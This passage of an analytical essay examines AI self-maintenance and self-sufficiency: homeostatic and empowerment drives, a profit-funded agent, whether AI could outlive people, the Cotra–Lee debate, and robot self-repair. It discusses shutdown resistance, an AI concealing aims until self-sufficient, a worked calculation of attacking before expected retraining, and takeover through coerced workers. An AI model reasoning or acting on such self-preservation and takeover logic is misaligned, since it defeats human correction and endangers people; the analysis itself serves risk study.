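Charging scores 4d − 10 more than obeying, so the robot disobeys whenever its battery is below 75%, even when it has plenty of power for the trip. If the developers raised the bonus for obeying above 36, the robot would obey at any charge from 10% up, but an owner who kept giving orders would drain its battery. The developers would also have to decide how much every other kind of order was worth compared with the robot's own needs.

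A battery set point gives a robot something weaker than a survival instinct. When the battery is full, moving earns the robot no reward, so without orders it would do best to stay on its charger. If it were switched off there, it would lose nothing because the battery would stay full. If it were switched off at 30%, it would lose the reward for charging. How much the robot resists being switched off would therefore depend on what its set points measure, and a set point for hours in operation would be much worse than one for charge.

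The agent also has to discount later rewards. Otherwise, its rewards over a day add up to the drive in the morning minus the drive in the evening, whatever happened in between. A robot that almost ran out of charge at noon would score as well as one that stayed charged all day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, earning the most reward is the same as keeping the total discounted drive as low as possible.

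Kiefer would deny that this robot has any motivation of its own, because its program could run on another machine. Kiefer thinks real desire requires a mind that cannot outlive its hardware. This might matter a great deal for whether we owe the robot anything, but the robot would still leave its owner waiting for the inhaler.

### Empowerment

A homeostatic agent needs someone to choose its set points. Empowerment is a more general measure of how well placed an agent is, whatever its needs. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Formally, empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later sensor readings:

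E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, the maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce.

One example is a robot on a tiled floor that can detect which tile it is on. At each step, it can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay put.

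| Situation | Tiles it can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, two steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Open floor, one step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner, one step | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locked in a cupboard | 1 | 0 bits |
| Flat battery or switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

If the floor were so slippery that every command sent the robot to a random tile, the robot could end up on any of five tiles, but its empowerment would be zero because its choice of command would not affect where it landed.

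Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and note that an agent that maximised its empowerment would naturally avoid dying. It would also avoid locked doors and anyone likely to switch it off, and it would have a use for almost any tool or key. The battery robot may seek nothing more once it is on its charger, but an empowerment-maximising robot would have a reason to resist shutdown even with a full battery. Under instrumental convergence, capable systems may come to seek power as a means to other goals, whereas this robot would seek it directly because its developers had asked it to.

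The same measure can apply to the person instead of the machine. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a person's empowerment as the influence their actions can have on what happens, given how the robot behaves. A working off switch lets the person choose between two outcomes, which amounts to one bit of empowerment. This falls to zero if the robot disables the switch, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have a reason to leave it alone. The robot would also have a reason to leave matches within a child's reach, because the measure counts options regardless of whether the person should have them.

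### From needing to survive to caring for others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think bodily needs could make AI safer. They hope that machines which can be hurt and can die will come to care about others, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A body can suffer damage that makes it harder for the agent to look after itself, and some damage is final.
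2. To survive for long, the agent has to keep its options open, so it should maximise its empowerment over the long run.
3. Other agents affect its options, and cooperation usually leaves everyone with more of them than conflict does.
4. An agent that is part of the world has no sharp boundary around itself. It can come to treat others it reliably coordinates with as part of itself, and so protect them.

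The first two steps lead only to self-preservation, and Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be easier to correct because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned how hard some damage is to undo to be wary of drastic actions. But it would learn to avoid only damage that closes off its own options. Cutting down a forest to make room for solar panels is also hard to undo, and it might leave a robot with more options.

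Step 3 depends on the agent needing others. A farmer looks after a cow for its milk, and has less reason to once it stops giving any. Similarly, a robot that depended on human technicians would have a reason to keep them alive and willing to help, but it would lose that reason once robots could do the repairs. This kind of care therefore protects us less as machines get better at maintaining themselves.

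Step 4 therefore has to produce care that lasts when the other agent is no longer useful. The best test so far is in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), which simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low. Only one agent had access to food. At each step it could eat the food or pass it to its partner, and the simulation ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

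Yoshida and Man compared four versions. In the first, the agent with the food had only its own needs. In the second, it could also observe whether its partner was hungry. In the third, the partner's hunger counted towards the agent's own drive, at half weight. The fourth combined this coupling with observation. Only the agents in the two coupled versions learned to share.

The agent's drive was about 3.00 when its energy was low and 0.05 when it was high, so eating when hungry earned it a reward of about 2.95. With the coupling, feeding a hungry partner earned half as much, about 1.47. When both were hungry, the agent would do better to eat first and then feed its partner. Without the coupling, feeding the partner earned nothing and risked leaving the agent hungry.

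In another experiment, both agents could move around and gather food, but each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Although either might later need help, they still didn't learn to help each other without the coupling.

This result seems to count against the idea that shared vulnerability leads to care, but the experiment was a rather weak test of it. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps and discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so help after its next accident counted for only about 5% as much as the same help now. Christov-Moore and colleagues write about agents that plan much further ahead, and such agents might learn to return favours.

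They cite the experiment as support for their view, arguing that care appeared once the agent's self included its partner. But the agents didn't extend themselves in this way, because Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's hunger into the drive. If Yoshida and Man had removed the agent's own hunger and kept only its partner's, the agent would presumably have shared even more readily. That suggests a caring robot needs a reward for other people's welfare and may not need to be vulnerable, though they didn't test a version without the agent's own hunger.

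The agents could also learn to recognise each other's needs by learning what their own outward expressions meant and using this to interpret their partner's. In one such test, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only observe, and for between 2,100 and 2,800 when its drive was coupled to its partner's. The method worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, so a robot couldn't use it to learn much about human pain from its own low battery.

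Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. The agent chose actions that kept as many different futures open as possible, and the pet's position counted as part of the future. If the agent can reach four places while the pet is shut in one, there are four combinations. If freeing the pet leaves the agent with two places and the pet with three, there are six, so the agent frees the pet, and it would free a wind-up toy for the same reason.

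Vulnerability may be part of why people care for one another, but it clearly isn't enough on its own. Every animal is vulnerable and mortal, but few look after strangers. Boudry and Friederich note that altruism evolves only in particular circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour.

### A vacuum cleaner and an agent that pays its own way

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock because it is programmed to, which makes this instructed self-maintenance. Keramati and Gutkin's formula fits the vacuum, since it acts to reduce its distance from a full battery, but the formula also fits a thermostat regulating room temperature, so the fit alone doesn't show that the vacuum has a real drive. If its dock is hidden, the vacuum searches for a while and then stops, whereas a robot with a real battery drive and some ability to learn might find an ordinary socket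 to charge from.

*Inherent Risks of “Survival Instinct” in Embodied AI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, a software project called Automaton. It has its own cryptocurrency wallet, has to trade at a profit to pay for its computing, and stops if its balance reaches zero. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, publicly criticised the design because of the incentives it creates. Liu and colleagues worry that such an agent would learn that fraud is more profitable than honest trading.

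Automaton has a goal because it is instructed to earn the money it needs to keep running and can plan how to do so. Stopping when the money runs out would not be enough to give it one, since a parking meter does the same without trying to get more. One way to test whether Automaton had a goal beyond its instructions would be to give it enough money for ten years and tell it to stop trading. If it stopped, that would show it had maintained itself only because it was instructed to. Continuing to trade in secret would suggest a further goal, which would be a serious problem for its developers.

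A large number of such agents could be dangerous even if every one of them passed this test. Suppose 1% of them cheat their customers, and that each month cheats have a 90% chance of staying solvent while honest agents have a 50% chance. Whenever an agent goes broke, its operators replace it with a copy of a surviving one. Cheats would make up about 26% of the agents after six months and about 92% after a year, although no agent had changed its behaviour and nobody had set out to breed dishonest ones. The operators would still be making all the copies, so in Boudry and Friederich's terms these agents would be domesticated, but success in the market would determine which agents were copied, favouring whatever kept them solvent.

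Liu and colleagues want regulators to restrict or prohibit experiments that tie an agent's lifespan to its profits. This would prevent the kind of selection in the example. Hossaini's ban on harvesting energy wouldn't, because the agents buy their electricity. But Liu and colleagues' proposal wouldn't stop a company from following the fairly ordinary business practice of closing its least profitable agents and copying the rest.

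## Whether AI could survive without people

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", the robots kill every human except a builder named Alquist. They spare him because he works with his hands, as they do. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal, but they can't make more robots. Their machines produce "only shapeless clods". Eight million robots have died in the past year, and within twenty years none will be left.

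In Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., the robots kill everyone except Alquist and then can't make more robots, because somebody burned the formula before the massacre and Alquist never learned it. When he asks the robots why they destroyed humanity, their leader answers, "We had learnt everything and could do everything." The robots met three of the four premises, since their aims conflicted with ours, they had physical reach, and nobody could stop them, but they couldn't keep going without people. Alquist finally hopes that two robots who have fallen in love will be able to reproduce. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, however, and a data centre couldn't reproduce that way.

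### The argument from dependence

The research group AI Impacts makes much the same point about real AI, arguing that both sides can lose a conflict. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate. The grid has many parts that can break, and people make and fit the replacements. Chips last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Its steps are spread around the world, and only a few companies can carry out each one. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. AI Impacts calls killing everyone "suicide" for an AI, because the AI would also destroy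 what keeps it running.

The argument is that instrumental convergence can give AI a reason to protect people. If a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to protect itself, then an AI with long-term goals has a reason to protect the people who run its power station.

One reader of the piece objects that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem as an AI in that position would, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. For example, the AI would only need to get each part of the supply chain working before the existing equipment wore out, rather than run the whole chain from the day after everyone died.

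### How long the hardware would last

Suppose that chips last six years on average and are equally likely to fail at any age. If nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · exp(−t/6)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half are gone after 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 years.

| Years without new chips | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 4.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 19% |
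| 20 | 4% |
| 28 | 1% |

Real chips probably fail more often as they age, which would make the table's later figures too high. But the table shows that losing chips wouldn't be an immediate problem. An AI that needed only 1% of the world's chips would have enough for almost 28 years, provided it could move the working ones to where it needed them.

Power would fail much sooner. Most power stations need regular fuel deliveries and people to deal with faults, so without people much of the grid would probably go down within days or weeks. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, until something broke that only a technician could fix. The AI's most urgent problem would therefore be electrical maintenance, which is much easier than making chips.

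The web page *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* turns this into a simple model that readers can adjust. It tracks human industry (H), industry that machines run by themselves (M), and working computers (C). Computers and machine industry change like this:

dC/dt = r_C · (S − C)

dM/dt = r_M · C · S · (1 − M) − δ · M

S is the industrial support available from people or machines. r_C is the rate at which computing adjusts, r_M is the rate at which machine industry grows, and δ is the rate at which machine industry wears out. A third equation describes how human industry recovers from damage while the AI disrupts it. If people vanished before machine industry existed, S would be zero, and the first equation would give the same decay as the chip example, with r_C equal to 1/6 per year.

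In this model, the durability of machines can determine whether an AI ever becomes self-sufficient, as well as when. The second equation implies that while people provide full support (C = S = 1), machine industry levels off at r_M/(r_M + δ). If r_M and δ are both 10% a year, it stops growing at half its maximum size. If machines need 60% of that maximum to support themselves, they will never become self-sufficient. Cutting wear (δ) to 2.5% a year would raise the limit to 80%.

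Users can also set how long the AI delays its attack. If it attacks early, it can bring down the industry its own computers depend on, which the page calls "joint collapse". It can survive if it waits until machine industry is mature. The page describes its numbers as illustrative, so they show that waiting matters but not which outcome is likely.

### RAND's analysis of extinction

The RAND team that listed four requirements for extinction began by trying to show that AI couldn't cause it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician looked for a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, and left aside whether it would try. They examined three methods:

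- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
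- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year.

The four requirements from this work were the aim itself, physical control, persuasion and concealment, and survival without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the overall conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still do considerable damage.

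The last requirement applies more to disease than to heating. After a pandemic, something would have to hunt down the survivors, and an AI that had lost its power supply couldn't do that. But the greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so if an AI had got people to release enough of them, the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI shut down. The AI would still have to hide enormous production from everyone who monitors the atmosphere, which may be why the team treats secrecy as essential.

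### When AI might become self-sufficient

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every person had died.

This standard is stricter than survival because it requires growth. A data centre that ran on old chips for 28 years wouldn't meet it. At first an AI might fit more copies of itself onto the same hardware by making its code more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations.

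The definition also depends on what work people have handed over to AI. If an AI could run a power station with robots but people still did the work, it wouldn't yet be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten.

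Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it will take much longer for AI to be able to survive without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra doesn't expect self-sufficient AI right away either. Earlier in 2026, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 2.5% chance that it would exist by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that some AI systems would by then be beyond even the US military's power to stop. In the scenario she had in mind, AI would automate AI research by the middle of the year, quickly surpass human experts, and then work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that companies were making each year,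 or with other machines already in use. Because the second estimate is only 0.5%, at least four-fifths of the 2.5% must be for cases where AI could survive without people but the military could still stop it.

### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Lee and Cotra start with robots' hands. Lee thinks the humanoids on sale today are far worse than people at handling objects, for instance at picking something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software controlling the robots, as it was with driverless cars. In late 2026, language models quickly got much better at controlling robot arms that hadn't changed, which favours her view. But Lee also says that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. So even if he is right about hands, they may not be what delays AI's self-sufficiency.

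Lee is more worried about repairs. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge, and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and repairing it takes another robot 20 hours, 80 hours are left for everything else. If the repair takes 120 hours, including the work of making spare parts, the robots can't keep themselves running. Adding more robots wouldn't help, because each one would need more repair work than it could do.

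The evidence on this point supports Lee, or at least gives Cotra little support. Most robot tests measure whether a robot can finish a task once or a few dozen times, so they are little guide to how often its joints will need replacing after a year of work in a mine. Better software could slow the wear by handling the machine more gently, and could diagnose faults sooner, but it can't stop a motor from wearing out.

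The third disagreement is about how quickly robots could be built at scale. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He gives the example of Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

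Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and production was doubling every year. The resulting numbers are closer to Lee's estimate than one might expect. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that a shortage of high-precision gearing limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. This implies that factories now make about 17,000 a year. If output doubled every year, they would have made about 17 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million in the thirteenth year. Starting from the higher projection of 82,000 for 2026 would shorten this by a little over two years.

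Production would also reach the gearing limit after about five years, unless suppliers expanded. Epoch AI notes that new robot factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Self-sufficiency within ten years is still possible, because 17 million robots might be enough, but the doubling would have to start more or less now, with robots already good enough to do the work.

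The last disagreement is about unwritten know-how. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

Cotra answers that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. If they haven't, she says, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would make chip factories much more profitable, since most of their routine work is presumably automated already. Cotra replies that chipmakers aren't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, so there will be strong pressure to build more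 factories.

While an AI learned by trial and error, its hardware would be wearing out. If it took twenty years to restart chip production, only 4% of the original chips would still work. That might be plenty for an AI that needed little computing power, but it would also have to maintain everything else by trial and error. Cotra's first answer therefore seems stronger, because the AI would learn while people were still around to correct its mistakes. Some know-how may even be recorded as a by-product of other work. If workers wore cameras so that an AI could direct them, the recordings would show how they dealt with problems that aren't in any manual.

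Clara Collier, who interviewed them, added that chipmaking is profitable enough for companies to automate it deliberately, but that it depends on thousands of suppliers with less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate the remaining work, much as a single language model learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of the work and keep paying people to do the rest, because that will be cheaper. An AI that wanted to outlive people would have a reason to automate the rest too, even if companies did not.

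### How many people an AI would need

A yes-or-no test of self-sufficiency misses the important difference between an AI that needs fifty million people and one that needs fifty. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of people helping willingly or under threat could be enough for a takeover.

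The share of work that still needs people limits how much total work a small group can support. If n people cooperate, a share s of the work needs people, and machines do the rest, the total is at most the work of n/s full-time workers. With 10,000 people and 1% of the work needing them, the limit is the work of one million full-time workers. If only 0.1% needs them, the limit is ten million.

| Share of work that needs people | The most that 10,000 people could support | People needed for 100 million worker-equivalents |
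|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% automation cuts the share of work that needs people from 1% to 0.1%, so it helps an AI as much as finding ten times as many people. The improvement might look small to outsiders because machines were already doing nearly all the work.

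The calculation assumes that people can be wherever the AI needs them. Lee thinks the need for people in so many places is the main reason thousands wouldn't be enough. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be at that mine, and the same is true of crawl spaces and telephone poles around the world. If the remaining work consisted of short jobs at 50,000 sites and none of them could wait, 10,000 people couldn't do it, even if each site needed only a few hours of work a week. An AI could reduce this problem by stockpiling materials or using fewer sites, but a smaller economy might have to do without some products.

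How skilled the people have to be also matters. An AI that depends on experienced chip engineers has to find them and keep them cooperating, but one that can direct people through an earpiece could use almost anyone. Lee thinks a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he expects it would still take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

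In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the decline in people's importance into three stages. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached this stage, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle if nobody could farm. A sector reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing people would increase output, as in chess, where computers now play better without human partners.

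Adequate manufacturing could be enough for a small AI population to survive. In the chip example, one-sixth of the chips fail each year. If machines could make one million chips a year without human help, the number in use would eventually settle at six million, whether it started at ten million or a billion. An AI that started with a billion would lose most of its computing power but would survive, as long as it could also maintain its power supply and robots.

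Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032. Its author's median is late 2034, for a somewhat harder version that also includes winning wars. Both dates fit well with Cotra's ten-year forecast and are hard to reconcile with Lee's. But people could still be essential at parity. If a factory would lose 99% of its output without its machines and 90% without its people, the AI is past parity, but removing the people would still be a disaster for it.

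### Whether dependence makes us safe

AI Impacts considers several objections to the idea that an AI won't harm us as long as it needs us, and some of its replies are better than others.

An AI might be able to persuade or force the people it needs to help until it could replace them. AI Impacts counters that it would need people with particular skills all over the world, and that getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. This is a good argument while the AI needs tens of millions of people, but it gets weaker as that number falls. The AI also may not need to persuade most of them. Power station workers, for example, would probably keep the electricity on even if an AI had taken control of the government, because it is their job, hospitals need the power, and a blackout would hurt their own families first.

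The AI could also hide its aims until it was self-sufficient. In a reply to *The AI apocalypse myth*, the AI persuades people to build a capable robot, uses robots for maintenance and power, has them build a factory that makes more robots, and kills everyone once it no longer needs people. AI Impacts thinks we would notice, because making chips or running a power grid is much easier to detect than deception. But in Cotra's forecast, companies build the factories openly because automation makes money, and they have good reason to welcome machines that need less help. We would probably know that AI was becoming self-sufficient, but we might not know that it intended to use its self-sufficiency in a way its owners hadn't planned.

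Not every AI would care about its own survival. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. That holds for the usual argument for takeover, but an AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. It might want to bring about a single event and have no use for a future afterward, or someone might have told it to kill as many people as possible. AI Impacts acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans and is worth considering for AI too.

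Even an AI that wanted to survive might attack before it could reliably manage without people if it expected them to shut it down anyway. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that its developers will retrain it within a year, and only a 20% chance of managing by itself if it kills everyone now. Its present goals then have a 10% chance of lasting if it waits and a 20% chance if it attacks. Finding and correcting a misaligned AI is our best protection, but the threat of losing its power supply would deter an AI least when it expects to be corrected. An AI could also be wrong about its own abilities, as Čapek's robots were. AI Impacts points out that killing everyone without first testing every necessary skill would be a huge gamble, but some AI systems may be overconfident.

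Finally, an AI might not need human-sized robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might resemble bacteria, which can multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If one such machine doubled every three hours, there would be about a trillion after five days, provided raw materials didn't run out. Production would no longer take decades, and the disputes about hands and elbow motors would no longer matter.

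The hard part is designing them. A self-copying microbe can't repair an electrical transformer, so the new machines would have to generate power and do computing themselves, or build larger machines that could. Lee accepts that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find some way to survive, but thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. Cotra thinks a very low probability for this route is hard to justify. They disagree about how quickly an AI much smarter than us could invent things, and today's robots provide almost no evidence about that.

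### Staying in control without killing everyone

An AI could also take over and keep people working. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world robustly while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that existential risk, as usually defined, includes some dystopias and collapses from which civilisation never recovers, as well as extinction. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep some of them alive but not to let them make the decisions.

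An AI that needs human workers may not need to keep very many people alive. Fifty million workers, for example, would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The total would be higher, because workers need food and medical care, and somebody has to raise their replacements. Still, billions of people do jobs that the AI wouldn't need done.

An opinion piece in Live Science, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, questions why a superintelligence would want to get rid of people when they already build data centres, expand chip production, mine rare earths and add power supply. That is a reasonable argument against an AI killing people early on, but it holds only while people are the cheapest way to get this work done. The reply to *The AI apocalypse myth* compares us to livestock. People depend on cows and chickens and keep enormous numbers of them alive, but the animals have not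 fared well under this arrangement.

Permanent control would also make it much easier for an AI to cause human extinction later. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in charge could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons under some pretext. Even governments with little technology have carried out genocides. The AI would have no reason to hurry, so it could wait until machines had taken over the last human jobs. It would then have robots and centuries to search for the isolated communities that RAND's team thought would be hard to reach.

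Until that point, the people who kept the AI running would have some bargaining power, because they could threaten to stop working. Tens of millions of workers in different countries would be hard to watch and even harder to replace. Ten thousand people in a few guarded towns would be in a much weaker position, particularly if the guards were robots.

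## Machines that repair, power and build machines

The more upkeep machines can do for each other, the fewer people an AI needs. Keeping robots going takes six kinds of work: recharging them, finding faults, swapping parts, making new parts, getting the materials, and building whole new robots. Some robots now recharge without help, but people still take part in the other five. Some researchers expect that if machines took over all the work, the machines' output could double about every year.

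### Changing a battery

Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, carries two batteries. Edwards (2025) reports in *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* that one battery runs low after about two hours of walking or four of standing. The robot then goes to a charging station, takes the battery out, puts it in a charging slot and fits a fresh one, while the second battery keeps the robot running. UBTECH says a swap takes at most three minutes. Boston Dynamics (2026) has announced the same ability for the production version of its humanoid, Atlas.

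According to Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robot Swaps Batteries Autonomously to Cut Downtime*, Atlas runs for about four hours on a charge and takes 90 minutes to recharge. If it had to wait at the charger, it could work about 73% of the time. A three-minute battery swap raises that to about 99%, and one spare battery is enough because it finishes charging long before the robot needs it.

People still have to install the station, supply it with electricity and replace batteries that no longer hold a charge, but nobody has to be there each day.

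### Finding a fault

Software can fix many faults without anyone touching the machine. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in April 2018, repair software in Facebook's data centres fixed 99.7% of failures in one common type of network switch and 75% of failures in the core devices, many of which ran other companies' software. The repair software alerted a technician when it couldn't fix a device.

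Robot makers have similar tools. The American company Figure reports that its software can find the cause of a fault in one of its humanoids in minutes, and that a robot with a minor fault can often keep working at a lower level. Figure has also built a service organisation to repair robots at customers' sites and in homes. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes the same division of labour in telecommunications, where software reports faults and field technicians mend the fibre or replace the module.

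Some faults are hard to diagnose without trying a repair. When a network link in one of Microsoft's data centres fails, a technician usually starts by unplugging and reconnecting the transceiver, a small device that turns electrical signals into light and back. If the link keeps failing, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, then replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch or network card. A system that could only read error messages would be unable to carry out even the first step.

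### Swapping a part in a data centre

Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), a Microsoft team, describe robots for the first two of these steps in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. One robot slides its gripper between the cables and pulls out a single transceiver. The other detaches the cable, photographs the ends of the fibres, cleans any that are dirty and reassembles the connection. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person. If it can't confirm that they are clean, it requests human help.

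The team grades data centres from level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to level 4, where no repair needs human supervision. In 2024 its robots were between level 2 (specialised tasks under supervision or by remote control) and level 3 (whole tasks with little supervision). The team thought running an entire data centre this way was "many years away" and wasn't yet working on laying new fibre.

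Progress since then has been substantial. Microsoft Research's project page *CRAFT* (2023, updated October 2026) describes a robot that removes and replaces every connector on a switch for GB200 AI chips. In another experiment, one arm parts the cables with a tool modelled on chopsticks while a second arm plugs in a transceiver. Microsoft doesn't give success rates on the page. These robots maintain the network, not each other, so a person presumably replaces a gripper when it wears out.

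Some robots are becoming easier to repair. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that any of Atlas's limbs can be replaced in under five minutes, though it doesn't specify who replaces them. A limb that a mechanic can change quickly is probably also easier for another robot to change. Alt and colleagues point out that a robot able to modify its own hardware could also remove the parts that keep it safe.

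### Columbia's robot metabolism

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in which a robot replaced part of its own body. The robots consist of identical motorised bars with magnets at both ends. Each bar is 28 centimetres long and can stretch to 43. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by toppling over. A seventh bar, used as a walking stick, makes it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

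In the repair experiment, the robot had to replace its walking stick:

1. It crawled up to a spare bar and attached itself to one end.
2. The old bar drew in its magnets, dropped off and rolled away down the slope.
3. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and swung it into place.
4. After about six minutes it was walking with the new stick.

The robot did this with its own motors, but a person steered it from a keyboard, as in all the physical experiments. The old bar wasn't really broken, since it detached by running its motors, as the bars do automatically when their batteries run low. A bar with a jammed motor might have stayed attached. The spare was a finished bar with a charged battery and more than $200 worth of materials.

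Building a robot from loose bars was harder. The operator needed dozens of attempts to fold a flat shape into a tetrahedron, along with a ledge for the shape to crawl off and an obstacle for it to lean on. Folding became easier once one robot could lift the parts of the next, but even then only three of the last ten attempts succeeded. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, though Wyder and colleagues think longer runs would eventually have produced one.

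Robot metabolism has been defined as growth in which a robot receives only energy and robot parts from outside, and no physical help except from similar robots. A robot can meet that definition while depending completely on a factory for parts. It can also take parts from other robots, which would be an important source if the factory closed.

### Making parts, getting materials and assembling robots

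Machines already do most of the cutting and moulding in modern factories. Figure's *BotQ*, which describes the company's factory, reports that some parts that used to take over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould. This is a big improvement for a company that makes thousands of identical robots, but it may be a step backwards for self-repair, because each mould makes only one shape. Robots that needed a few copies each of a hundred different parts would be better off with the slow cutting machine.

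Figure assembles its actuators, hands and batteries itself, but it buys many of the parts and has had to vet hundreds of suppliers. Boston Dynamics gets Atlas's actuators from Hyundai Mobis. None of these companies has its robots mine ore or refine metal, and Columbia's robots started with finished bars. Mines use a lot of machinery, but that is still far from robots supplying their own factory.

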